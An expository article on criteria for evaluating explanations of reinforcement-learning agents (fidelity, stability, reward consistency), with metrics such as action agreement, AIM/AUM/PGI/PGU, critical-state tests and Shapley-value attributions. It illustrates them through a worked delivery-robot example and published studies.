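# Fidelity, stability and reward consistency: criteria for judging explanations of AI agents

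## Agents, explanations and the criteria for judging them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that bring it a high total reward. Researchers have used it to build game players that beat human professionals, and to control robots and industrial equipment. Most such agents now choose their actions with a deep neural network, and nobody can tell why an agent took an action by reading the network's parameters. Researchers in the field of explainable reinforcement learning try to provide those reasons in a form people can follow. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers.

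Researchers have found it hard to agree on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Three criteria matter most for agents. Fidelity means that an explanation accurately describes how the agent chooses. Stability means that similar cases get similar explanations, and reward consistency means that an explanation accounts for the rewards the agent receives.

### States, rewards and values

The usual formal model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, a set of features such as positions, speeds or the pixels of a screen. The agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a numerical reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state, while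 a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game.

Agents learn to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Chance can enter through both the environment and the policy, so the return from the same state varies from run to run. Two value functions describe its average. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define the second of them, the action value, as the expected return after a given action in a given state. Side by side the two are:

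$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid a_t = a,\ s_t = s]$$

$V$ is the average return from a state when the agent follows its policy throughout. $Q$ is the average return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows its policy afterwards. Averaging $Q$ over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one, gives $V$. Many deep agents train a neural network to approximate $Q$ and then take the action with the highest output. The network's output is an estimate and may be wrong. The realised reward is what the agent actually receives from the environment.

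### A delivery robot

A small invented example illustrates these terms with numbers. A delivery robot starts each trip with a battery level $b$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sign in front of it points left or right with equal probability. The state is the battery level and the sign, and the possible actions are to charge, go left or go right. The robot's policy is to charge if $b$ is below 0.3 and otherwise to follow the sign. The rewards are as follows.

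| Battery | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | charge | 8 |
| below 0.3 | drive, by either route | −20 |
| 0.3 or above | drive, by either route | 10 |

Each decision is separate here, so the return is a single reward, and $V$ is 8 when the battery is low and 10 when it is not. The robot charges on 30% of trips and follows the sign on the rest, which gives an expected reward of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4. The reward on any trip is always 8 or 10, and 9.4 is the best forecast for someone who has not yet seen the battery level. A robot that ignored its battery and always followed the sign would average 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 10 = 1, so the battery level greatly affects the reward. The sign determines which way the robot turns but does not affect its reward.

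### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its influence on the agent's choice. One common way to compute the scores is to alter a feature and measure how much the agent's output changes. Another is to take the gradient of the output with respect to the feature. For the robot, an attribution would have one score for the battery and one for the sign. For an agent that plays from screen images, the attribution is usually a heat map laid over the image.

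A surrogate policy is a simpler, readable policy, often a decision tree, that a researcher trains to imitate the agent. The robot's own rule would fit in a tree with two questions, but a real agent's rule rarely fits a tree so well. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates, half of them with decision trees, and another 54 that train a readable policy from the start. The problem of a mismatch between explanation and policy always arises with a surrogate, but hardly arises with a policy that is readable from the start, because that policy is its own explanation.

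Another kind of explanation, a summary by critical states, shows the agent in the situations where its choice matters most to the return. For the robot, these are the low-battery states, where a wrong choice turns a gain of 8 into a loss of 20. A forecast of rewards gives the reward or return that should follow from an action. Some forecasts split this by source, so that a user can see, for instance, how much of a route's appeal comes from speed and how much from safety.

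### Why a sequence of decisions is harder to explain

Many of these techniques began with classifiers, programs that sort one input at a time into categories. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues trace this emphasis on classifiers to a research programme that shaped much of the modern field, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They point out that when researchers apply such a technique to an agent, an attribution may reveal which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle what follows.

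Explaining an agent's action is difficult partly because the reward that justifies it may arrive many steps later, and the present state may show no sign of it. Suppose the robot gets no immediate reward for charging, but charging makes a delivery possible an hour later. A perfect account of which features led it to charge would still leave out why charging was worthwhile.

An agent's actions also affect which states come next, whereas a classifier's label for one photograph does not change which photograph it gets next. Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* explains that a surrogate that departs from the agent in a few states moves on to different states, and the two policies can drift into separate regions of the task. Because of this problem, called covariate shift, a surrogate can imitate the agent well on recordings of the agent's behaviour and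 still behave quite differently when it runs by itself.

Actions in a Markov decision process also lack correct labels. With a photograph of a cat, one can check both the classifier and its explanation against the correct label, but several different actions may have equally good consequences, and an agent's performance shows only in the return. For reasons like these, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) concludes that recent evaluation frameworks, built for attributions in static supervised learning, do not apply directly to agents' policies.

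### Where the criteria come from

The criteria predate deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers tried to extract if-then rules from trained neural networks, and *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed four criteria for judging the results: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) gives the usual measures. Fidelity is the percentage of test examples that the rules and the network classify the same way. Accuracy is the percentage that the rules classify correctly. The rules are consistent if those extracted under different training sessions classify the test examples the same way. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

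Zhou's own contribution was to show that two criteria on the list, accuracy and fidelity, conflict. When the network gets a test example wrong, rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy, and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Zhou proposed choosing between the two criteria according to the rules' purpose. If the rules are to replace the network, fidelity is irrelevant. If they are to show how the network works, accuracy is irrelevant, and rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable because they hide its errors.

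Bewley applied this argument to agents. Since there are no correct actions, accuracy has no direct counterpart, and the nearest substitute is the average return a surrogate gets when it performs the task itself. Very different policies can get the same average return, so it is a poor guide to fidelity. A surrogate that gets a high return would be a poor explanation of an agent that performs badly.

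Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, returned to the search for measures that need no human judges. The motive was distrust of user studies, which can reward an explanation for pleasing people even when it has little to do with the system's logic. Rosenfeld also cites an experiment with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations made performance worse. The proposal has four metrics:

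- D, the difference in performance between the agent's model and the logic that the explanation presents;
- R, the number of rules in the explanation;
- F, the number of input features it uses;
- S, its stability, which one estimates by resampling the data slightly and checking how similar the new explanations are to each other.

R, F and S can each become a penalty on performance. With a penalty of 0.005 for every rule after the first, for example, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02. D is a weak measure of fidelity because it compares only how often two models are right. If a black-box model is right on 99.5% of medical scans and a readable one on 95.5%, D is four percentage points. Rosenfeld treats a difference of zero as showing that the two models are equivalent, but they could still make their mistakes on different patients. Bewley makes the same point about average returns.

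Later evaluation work mostly compares decisions, or what they depend on, and its main criteria are fidelity and stability. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives a good argument for stability. If nearly identical cases receive very different explanations, it is not credible that all the explanations are right. The paper also lists sparsity, a criterion derived from comprehensibility that counts how many features an explanation marks as important. For agents specifically, *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark of six games with four measures of fidelity and one of stability. It leaves out human judgement on the grounds that it is costly, varies with the testers' skill and tends to favour persuasive explanations.

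Reward plays almost no part in judging explanations. The sample code that Xiong and colleagues give for running an explainer takes the states and actions from the data set and drops the reward column. Qing and colleagues include reward among their objective criteria, alongside fidelity and robustness, but they use it to check that making an agent explainable has not reduced its performance too much. It does not test whether the explanation relates to the reward. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls for that test, arguing that an agent trains to earn reward, not to reproduce labelled actions, so an explanation should identify the features on which the agent's reward depends.

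### Three definitions and an ambiguous word

Fidelity, which some papers call faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the policy does and what its choices depend on. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the training run or the time step changes slightly. Reward consistency is how well an explanation accounts for the rewards the agent receives. When the robot turns left, fidelity requires the explanation to mention the sign. Stability requires nearly the same explanation at a battery level of 0.61 as at 0.60. Reward consistency requires the explanation to account for the trip's reward of 10, which it can do by mentioning only the battery.

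The literature uses the word "consistency" in at least four senses. In the 1995 list it means agreement between rules from different training sessions, which is a form of stability. Dai and colleagues use it more narrowly to mean that an explanation method gives similar results when it runs again on the same input with a different random seed. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which tests surrogates on tasks from the video game StarCraft II, uses it for the accuracy with which a surrogate predicts the original agent's actions. This is a measure of fidelity, and "action agreement" would be a clearer name for it. Yang and colleagues mean agreement in rewards. A surrogate of the delivery robot that always took the left-hand route when the battery allowed it would take the wrong turn every time the sign said right, but it would still be consistent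 in Yang's sense because it would earn exactly what the robot earns.

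## Fidelity: whether an explanation is true to the policy

Researchers measure fidelity differently for different kinds of explanation, and the same explanation can pass one test and fail another. For a surrogate policy, they count how often its action matches the agent's. For an attribution, they alter the features and see how the agent's output changes. For a summary made up of critical states, they disturb the agent in those states and measure the change in return.

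### Action agreement

For a surrogate $\hat\pi$, the usual measure is the share of states in which it picks the agent's action:

$$\text{Agreement}(\hat\pi) = \Pr_{s \sim D}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of states on which the researcher compares the two policies. A score of 1 means the policies act alike in every sampled state. Surrogates often score lower, and *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* seeks a better method because of these frequent mismatches with the agent's behaviour.

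Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agreement can also test attributions once they are turned into predictions. For each feature, they found the action it favoured most. In Pac-Man, a food pellet to the west of the agent would normally favour going west. They then took a vote among all the features within a certain distance of the agent and compared the winning action with the agent's own. In most of the games, agreement peaked at an intermediate distance, which they took as a sign of how far ahead the agent looks. In Space Invaders, it peaked when only the nearest features voted. They also tracked agreement during training. For an agent that had not yet won a Pac-Man match, agreement on ghosts was already nearly as high as for fully trained agents, so it had apparently learned to avoid ghosts before it learned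 to clear the food.

A high agreement score can be easy to get when one action dominates, so it means little unless it is compared with the score of a trivial rule. In the Flappy Bird data that Xiong and colleagues collected for their benchmark, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. A surrogate that never flaps would therefore agree with the agent in about 91% of states but be useless for understanding when the agent flaps. A surrogate of the delivery robot that ignores the battery and always follows the sign has 70% agreement with the robot.

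Even perfect agreement doesn't show what the agent's choice depends on. Suppose the robot had a warning lamp that came on whenever the battery fell below 0.3. A decision tree that read the lamp would match the robot on every trip, although the robot reads the battery level and ignores the lamp. The two would differ only if the lamp broke. A researcher has to change the features to find out which ones a policy uses.

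### Masking and perturbing features

If an attribution ranks features correctly, the agent should react strongly to changes in the highest-ranked features and hardly at all to changes in the lowest-ranked ones. Xiong and colleagues use four measures based on this idea. For AIM and AUM, they replace features with a fixed value, such as zero, and check whether the agent still takes the same action. For PGI and PGU, they add a little random noise and measure how much the network's output for the chosen action changes.

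Let $s_{\text{top}\to 0}$ be the state with its $k$ highest-ranked features set to zero, and $s_{\text{top}+\varepsilon}$ the state with noise on those features. The subscript "low" does the same for the $k$ lowest-ranked features. With $f$ for the network's output, the four measures are:

$$\text{AIM}_k = \Pr\big[\pi(s_{\text{top}\to 0}) = \pi(s)\big], \qquad \text{AUM}_k = \Pr\big[\pi(s_{\text{low}\to 0}) = \pi(s)\big]$$

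$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(s) - f(s_{\text{top}+\varepsilon})\big|, \qquad \text{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(s) - f(s_{\text{low}+\varepsilon})\big|$$

| Measure | Full name | Score for a faithful attribution |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | accuracy, important features masked | low, because the agent changes its action |
| AUM | accuracy, unimportant features masked | high, because the agent keeps its action |
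| PGI | prediction gap, important features perturbed | high, because the output moves a lot |
| PGU | prediction gap, unimportant features perturbed | low, because the output barely moves |

Xiong and colleagues at one point describe AUM as a disparity, which would make a low score good, but they treat a high score as good in their results. AIM and AUM lie between 0 and 1. PGI and PGU are in the units of the network's output, so their values are comparable between two attributions of one agent but not between attributions of different agents.

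Two scoring choices affect the results. Xiong and colleagues average over all values of $k$, so that no method benefits from a convenient cut-off. They also rank the features twice, by raw score and by absolute size, and keep whichever ranking gives the better result, because some methods give negative scores to features that count against the chosen action. Keeping the better ranking gives those methods a small advantage, because the two rankings are identical for the others.

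### Two tests of the robot's battery

In the robot example, masking and noise can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose the robot's battery is at 0.8, the sign points left, and an attribution ranks the battery first. Setting the battery reading to zero makes the robot charge instead of turning left. The action has changed, so the attribution gets the best possible AIM for this state.

If the reading stays at 0.8 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the reading would have to fall by more than 0.5, or ten standard deviations, before the robot acted differently. The value of driving is also 10 throughout that range, so an output that tracked the value would not change either. PGI is therefore zero, the worst possible score, although the attribution and the decision are the same as before.

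Both results are correct. The noise test measures whether a slightly different battery level would matter. At 0.8 it would not, but at 0.31 the same noise would make the robot charge about 42% of the time. The masking test compares the present battery level with an empty battery, and that difference matters a lot.

The result of masking also depends on the reference value. Setting the battery reading to zero leaves the action unchanged on the 30% of trips when the robot was going to charge anyway, so AIM across all trips is 0.3. Setting it to full leaves the action unchanged on the other 70%, so AIM is 0.7. Using zero also makes the battery seem irrelevant on the very trips when the robot charges because its battery is low.

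Results for real agents also differ by metric. Xiong and colleagues' method, which uses Shapley values to divide credit among the features, did best on AIM and AUM but was only average on PGI and PGU.

### Disturbing the agent at critical states

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) devised the standard test for explanations that summarize an agent's behavior by its critical states. They find the longest unbroken run among the steps that an explanation ranks as most important in a recorded episode. They then replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run, make the agent act at random until the run ends, and let it finish the episode using its own policy. If the steps were critical, the final reward should change a lot.

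The score also takes the length of the run into account, since a long stretch of random play would damage almost any episode. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, write it as

$$F = \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

where $d$ is the change in reward, $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, $l$ the length of the run and $L$ the length of the episode. A high score means high fidelity. Guo and colleagues used the same formula with the opposite sign, so in their results a low score is good, and anyone comparing the two papers has to allow for that. If 10 random steps in an episode of 100 cost half the possible reward, $F$ is log 5, or about 1.6. If the same loss takes 40 random steps, $F$ is only about 0.2.

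The longest run may contain only a small fraction of the steps an explanation marks as important, especially if those steps are scattered. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a better test might use several runs. *RICE* (2024) instead slides a fixed-width window along the episode and randomises the stretch with the highest average importance.

Cheng and colleagues also built a method for finding critical steps. They train a second network, the mask, to replace the agent's action with a random one as often as possible while keeping the total reward close to what the agent normally earns. The critical steps are those at which the mask keeps the agent's action. In Pong, these are mostly the moments when the ball is coming towards the agent's paddle. When the ball is flying away, the agent can move at random without harm. Across ten games, the mask changed the expected reward by 5% on average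 and by 15% at most. This amounts to a reverse of the usual test, in which disturbing the steps that an explanation ranks as unimportant should make little difference. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes it as the dual of the usual test.

The mask scored higher on $F$ than three earlier methods in every game. One of those methods ranks states by their value $V$. When Cheng and colleagues used each method to choose 10% of the agent's steps in Pong and randomised them, the agent's winning rate fell by 85 percentage points with the mask and by 0.4 with the value method. The gap was much smaller in StarCraft II, where the rate fell by 83 points with the mask and by 77 with the value method.

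Ranking states by value can go wrong because a state can have a high value even when the choice made there matters little. The delivery robot's high-battery states rank first, but its critical states are the low-battery ones, where a wrong choice has serious consequences.

This measure uses reward, although the papers call it fidelity. It identifies the moments on which the return depends, but not why the agent chose as it did. Since the sign has no effect on the robot's reward, a test based on reward would never detect that the robot follows it. The measure also differs from reward consistency, because an explanation can identify the decisive moments of a game without accounting for the rewards that the agent received.

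Because the formula uses the absolute value of $d$, a disturbance that helps a bad agent counts as much as one that hurts a good agent. Cheng and colleagues note that their method may also miss important states whose good and bad effects on the final reward cancel out. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which extends the approach to teams of agents, defines "fidelity" differently, as how similarly the agents behave when they share a mask. It measures the loss of reward after a disturbance separately. Its fidelity of 0.91 in the game Connect 4 therefore cannot be compared with the scores above.

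### Which states the test samples

All of these scores are averages over a set of states, so a different set can give a different score. The surrogate that always follows the sign agrees with the robot on 70% of trips when all battery levels are equally likely. If a depot always sends the robot out with at least half a charge, agreement rises to 100%. If the robot starts every trip below 0.3, agreement falls to zero. The problem is worse for explanations fitted to recorded episodes. Cheng, Yu and Xing note that these explanations are limited in what they can reveal about states missing from the recordings.

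In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) deliberately measured fidelity under unusual conditions. Their explanation is a graph in which each cluster of similar states has an English description, and arrows show the actions that lead from one cluster to another. The graph also includes estimates of the reward and the risk of collision. In their main experiment, the agent had to reach a goal in a simulated space without hitting obstacles. They counted how often the action in the graph matched the agent's action over about 2,000 time steps, and averaged the results of five graphs.

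In normal operation, the graph matched 63.4% of the agent's actions. Shefin and colleagues then attacked the agent by letting a hostile policy choose some of its actions in risky states. At an attack rate of 50%, the match fell to 42.8%. The change in the states the agent visited does not fully explain the fall, because some of the actions were the attacker's and they built new graphs for the agent under attack. Still, someone who saw only the 63.4% figure would have expected too much of the method in the dangerous situations it was designed for.

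They also tested three agents with added protection against the attack, and the graph matched only 32% to 34% of their actions. Two of these agents switch between an ordinary policy and a safe one, so the researchers also checked whether the graph identified the active policy. For one agent it did so 94.7% of the time, even though it matched only 31.7% of that agent's actions. Shefin and colleagues attribute the high figure to the fact that the ordinary policy made most of the decisions, which is the same problem seen with Flappy Bird.

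### Fidelity and plausibility

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people expect. People easily confuse plausibility with fidelity because they tend to check an explanation by asking whether it makes sense. Cheng and colleagues asked 41 participants to watch videos of a simulated penalty shoot-out, with the critical moments marked by four methods, including a mask, and to choose the marking that best matched their intuition. The mask's marking was the choice of 71% of participants for a nearly optimal player and 59% for a weaker one. The researchers concluded that the mask helps people understand the agent. But the study measured plausibility, and a weak player may well lose for reasons no viewer would guess.

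This was a known problem with saliency maps, another name for heat-map attributions. Chen and colleagues complained in 2020 that most evaluations of these maps relied on subjective judgements about which features the agent should consider. They cited a study from the same year as evidence that people's readings of the maps can be misleading. In that study, Atrey, Clary and Jensen ran counterfactual experiments on deep reinforcement learning agents in games, changing something and checking whether the agent responded as the reading implied.

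Chen and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a Pac-Man agent. Some maps gave high scores to food on the far side of the maze, which looked wrong to anyone who knew the game. The maps could still have been faithful, because the agent might have been responding to distant food. To test this, they altered all the features at a given distance from the agent, across 6,000 states, and counted how often its action changed. Altering distant features rarely changed the action. This intervention showed that the maps were unfaithful as well as implausible.

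People's success in using an explanation is not a reliable guide to its fidelity either. Shefin and colleagues asked participants what their agents would do, why, and whether they would reach the goal. With the full graphs, participants answered 77% of the questions correctly for the protected agents and 60% for the unprotected agent under attack. But the graphs were less faithful to the protected agents, matching about a third of their actions compared with 43% of the unprotected agent's. The agents also differed in other respects, and participants could answer some of the questions from the general course of events.

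The most careful recent evidence comes from image classifiers, and it may not carry over to agents. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks to recognise items of clothing in images that also contained a misleading shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually appeared with a certain kind of item. They tried several ways of training the networks to attend to the clothing, and separately measured the effects on the networks' behaviour, the plausibility of their explanations and fidelity.

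- Training on images of the clothing alone did most for behaviour. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average when the shortcut no longer helped.
- Penalising explanations that pointed outside the clothing did most for plausibility. The share of the attribution that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy rose by 1.6 at most.
- Neither approach reliably improved fidelity, which they measured by altering features in the order of their ranking and watching the output.

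In one setting, where the background was the shortcut, the first approach made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods tested. Some of the original explanations were highly faithful because they highlighted the coloured square, which the network was using. A faithful explanation of a bad policy should look bad. If a designer rejects it for that reason and trains the network until its explanations look sensible, the network may still use the shortcut while its explanations no longer show it.

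### States that never occur

Tests that alter features may create states that are impossible in the environment. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to methods that perturb states at random, and add that a reference value of zero may have no meaning. In an ordinary photograph, zeros make a black image, but in a game state they may correspond to nothing. If the robot's sign is −1 for left and 1 for right, zero indicates neither direction. The robot has never seen such a sign, so its response may be an accident of its training.

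The objection matters because the agent may have changed its action in response to a state unlike any it had seen, rather than to the loss of an important feature. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own results. They found that attributions based on gradients were mostly worse at reconstructing the agent's actions than those that removed one feature at a time, and they suggest that averaging over meaningless inputs hurt the gradient methods. But Xiong and colleagues, who scored attributions by masking and noise, found the gradient methods better. Which family of methods looks more faithful may therefore depend on the test.

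One response is to make only changes that the environment could make. In Pac-Man, removing a whole pellet instead of blanking out a patch of pixels leaves an ordinary position. This requires knowing what the objects are, and some features have no natural "absent" value. Small noise is easier to apply and usually stays close to real states, but in the example of the robot at 0.8, it fails to reveal that the battery matters at all. Xiong and colleagues also object that perturbation lacks a firm theoretical basis, because a complex network can react quite differently to changes of different sizes and directions.

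Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by changing actions instead of states. Editing an action in a recorded episode would make the rest of the recording invalid, because the later states depended on that action. So they replay the episode, take random actions at the chosen moments and let the agent finish, which means the environment produces every state in the test. This is the strongest solution for critical states, but it cannot test which features of a state the agent used. The random actions may also lead to real states that the agent would never reach by itself, in which case the loss of reward partly reflects how badly the agent recovers from unfamiliar situations. The test also needs a simulator, because random actions would be dangerous in a real car, for example.

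Dembinsky and colleagues give a more modest defence of altering features. They treat a fidelity score as a measure of how sensitive the model is to one specified kind of change, not as proof that an explanation is correct in general. They ran their fidelity test with both average values and random noise as the replacement and reached similar conclusions, which makes it less likely that the results are an artefact of the replacement method. On this view, the impossible states are tolerable as long as the researcher reports how the features were changed. For the robot at 0.8, "the battery matters" is true compared with an empty battery but false for changes of 0.05, so a fidelity score is hard to interpret without knowing which change was tested.

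## Explaining what an agent does, what it achieves and what is predicted

Before testing an attribution for fidelity, a researcher has to decide what it should be faithful to. Masking and noise tests compare it with the agent's choice of action, but a feature may also affect how much reward the agent gets, or how much someone expects it to get. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) therefore distinguishes between behaviour, which is how the agent acts; outcomes, which are measurable consequences such as the return; and predictions, which are estimates of outcomes made by the agent or an observer.

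Their example is a self-driving car that finds its way by road signs. Each sign gives the direction and distance to the destination, and the car follows the direction. At the first junction, the sign gives a distance of 10 miles and points right, so the car turns right. The sign's direction explains the turn but has no effect on the distance travelled, because the route to the left is equally long. The sign's distance helps an observer predict how long the trip will be, although it has no effect on the turn.

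### Shapley values

Beechey and colleagues measure each feature's influence by its Shapley value, a 1953 concept from game theory that divides the payoff of a joint effort fairly among the players. A game consists of a set of players $F$ and a function $v$ that gives the payoff $v(C)$ of every group $C$ of players. Suppose a parliament has two parties with 49 seats each and one party with 2. A group of parties has a payoff of 1 if it holds a majority and 0 if not. Any two parties hold a majority together and no party holds one alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, despite their different sizes.

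To compute the values, imagine the players joining one at a time, in every possible order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in $C$ come before player $i$. This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

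- Efficiency: the shares add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty group.
- Linearity: if a new game is a weighted sum of two others, so is each player's share.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

Shapley values explain a model by treating its features as players in a game. The payoff is the model's output when only some of the features are known. The Shapley axioms guarantee a consistent division of the payoff, but the researcher still has to choose the payoff. Beechey and colleagues define three games for agents in their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). The payoffs are an action probability, an expected return and an estimate of that return.

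### Credit for an action

In the first game, the payoff is the probability that the agent takes a given action when it sees only the features in $C$. This requires an assumption about what the agent does when a feature is hidden. Beechey and colleagues show how much this assumption matters by comparing two agents at the first junction. Agent A follows the arrow if the arrow is visible and otherwise turns at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either a right arrow or a distance of 10 miles, and otherwise turns at random.

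| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of turning right, both features known | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credit to direction | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Credit to distance | 0 | 0.25 |

For agent A, learning the direction raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 whether or not the agent already knows the distance, so the direction's credit is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. For agent B, learning the direction raises the probability only if the agent doesn't already know the distance, so the credit is ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25. The two agents act identically whenever the whole sign is visible, so a recording of normal driving could not show which explanation is right.

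For the general case, Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features:

$$\tilde\pi^a_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big]$$

This policy is closer to the original in mean squared error than any other policy that uses only the known features. But it can credit a feature that the agent ignores. The car meets a sign with a right arrow and 10 miles, then one with a left arrow and 2 miles, so either the arrow or the distance shows which junction it has reached. The averaging rule gives each feature 0.25, which is agent B's explanation, although the car does not use the distance. Similarly, when the delivery robot charges, the battery and the low-battery warning lamp would get 0.35 each, although the robot ignores the lamp.

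An alternative, the marginal rule, fills in the hidden features with values from other states, whatever the known features are. It gives the lamp 0 and the battery 0.7, but it also runs the policy on states that never occur, such as a lit lamp with a full battery. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first rule, known as conditional, for that reason, and add that neural networks tend to use every feature at least a little. However, conditional credit measures how much a feature reveals about the agent's action. Marginal credit is more relevant to fidelity to what the agent's choice depends on, because it measures how the policy responds to the feature itself, though the use of impossible states remains a concern.

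A user also cannot average these credits over the states the agent visits to see which features matter most overall. Beechey and colleagues prove that under the conditional rule the average is zero for every feature. For example, the robot's battery adds 0.7 to the probability of charging on 30% of trips and subtracts 0.3 on the other 70%, which averages to zero.

### Credit for the return and for the forecast

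In the second game, the payoff is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent knows only the features in $C$ there. The agent follows the averaged policy whenever it is in $s$ and its normal policy everywhere else, so the credit reflects only the information in that state. In the third game, the payoff is the forecast of someone who knows only the features in $C$. With $\mu$ for the partly blind policy and $\hat V$ for an estimate of the value function, the two payoffs are:

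$$\tilde v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big], \qquad \hat v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big]$$

The car gets −1 for each action and an extra 10 on arrival. Its return from the first junction is 8 whichever way it turns, so both features get zero credit for the outcome. At the second junction, a wrong turn ends the trip. A car that turned at random there would average 4 instead of 9. The direction gets all 5 points of this difference for agent A, while the two features get 2.5 each for agent B. An observer who knew neither feature would forecast 8.5, the average for the two junctions. At the first junction, either feature lowers the forecast to 8, so each gets −0.25. The arrow gets this credit only because a right arrow on this trip means the car is still far away.

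For the delivery robot, a feature can help in one game and hurt in another. Suppose the robot's battery is at 0.2, so it charges and earns 8. If it could not read its battery, it would charge 30% of the time and drive 70% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11.6. An observer who could not see the battery level would forecast a reward of 9.4.

| Payoff | Battery hidden | Battery known | Credit to battery | Credit to sign |
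|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of charging | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Expected reward | −11.6 | 8 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Forecast of the reward | 9.4 | 8 | −1.4 | 0 |

Reading the battery raises the reward because it prevents a disastrous drive. It lowers the forecast because trips with a low battery earn less reward. If the battery is at 0.8 and the robot follows the sign left, the sign gets a credit of 0.425 in the game that explains the turn and zero in the other two.

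Beechey and colleagues found a similar reversal in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with two-letter codes made of A and B. After the guess AA, a clue that one letter is correct leaves two possible codes. The clue gets positive credit for the agent's next guess and for its return, but negative credit for the forecast, because a clue that no letters are correct would have left only one code.

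### Attributions of value functions

Several research teams have applied SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, to an agent's value function. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued that the results do not explain the agent's performance. A value function gives the expected return of a policy that sees every feature. Hiding a feature from the value function changes the forecast, but the forecast is still for an agent that sees every feature. The calculation does not account for how the agent would act without the hidden feature, so it belongs to the prediction game.

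In one example, an agent moves through a small grid where the best action is always to go north. The return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. Knowing its coordinates makes no difference to what the agent does or earns, yet an attribution of the value function gives the vertical coordinate a credit of −0.5 in a lower square. In another example, an optimal agent plays noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. It always draws, so every state has a value of zero. An attribution of the value function therefore gives zero to every square, including the two opposing marks that force the agent to block. The outcome game gives those two squares the most credit.

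These examples are extreme, since the policy never varies in the first and the value never varies in the second. The researchers acknowledge this, but report that the two kinds of credit also differed in every other task they tried, including a random grid with 80 states. They differ for the delivery robot too, even though both its actions and its values vary. Anyone who took −1.4 as the effect of the battery reading on performance would get the sign wrong.

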